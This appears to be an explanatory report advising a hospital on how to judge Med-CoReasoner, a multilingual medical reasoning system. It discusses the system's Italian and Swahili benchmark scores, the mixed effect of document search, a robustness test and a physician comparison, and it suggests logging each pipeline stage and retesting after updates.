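| DeepSeek-3.2 | Italian | 81.3% | 85.3% | 69.0% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | Swahili | 68.1% | 82.2% | 51.7% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | Italian | 77.5% | 79.1% | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | Swahili | 51.0% | 50.8% | 27.2% | 39.0% |

Scores in Italian rose by between 1.6 and 5.1 points. Scores in Swahili usually rose more, though not for Qwen3-30B on Global MMLU. These results don't show whether the system narrows the gap with English, because the team didn't publish English scores. Extra reasoning and document search might have raised English scores too.

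Much of the gain in Italian may not come from reasoning in two languages. The team also tested ordinary step-by-step reasoning with document search, apparently using GPT-4o. In Italian, this method scored 83.4% on Global MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-ProX, while Med-CoReasoner running on GPT-4o scored 84.5% and 73.1%. The difference on MMLU-ProX is three of the 687 questions. A hospital might reasonably choose the simpler design, which is faster and cheaper to run.

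Document search had inconsistent effects. Adding it to ordinary reasoning raised the Italian scores by 1.3 to 1.5 points. But removing it from Med-CoReasoner slightly raised that system's score on the Italian MMLU-ProX questions, perhaps because some of the documents were irrelevant or contradictory. So the supplier's evidence that search helps in one product, or in English, can't replace a test of the Italian version.

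The team also deliberately matched some concepts to the wrong English counterparts. Ten such errors lowered accuracy in French only slightly, from 77.4% to 75.5%. The team takes this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the combined list of concepts has little influence on the answer.

Four physicians compared Med-CoReasoner's explanations with GPT-5.1's on 40 questions in Spanish, Chinese, Korean and Japanese. For fit with local practice, they preferred Med-CoReasoner's in 52.5% of cases and found no difference in 32.5%. For safety, they preferred Med-CoReasoner's in 40% and found no difference in 50%. Both systems answered all 40 questions correctly, so the comparison doesn't show which is safer when it makes a mistake. No Italian physician took part.

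For its own test, the hospital should ask the supplier to record the original question, any translation, the documents found, the answer before translation and the final text. If a patient's "pressione bassa" (low blood pressure) becomes "low mood" in English, the hospital can then see that the error came from the translation and that replacing the medical model won't fix it. The hospital could also run the same cases with search or translation switched off to see whether each component is worth keeping in Italian. It should repeat the test after any update, using some new questions, because a better search program or a newer model can change the Italian answers even if the English ones stay the same.
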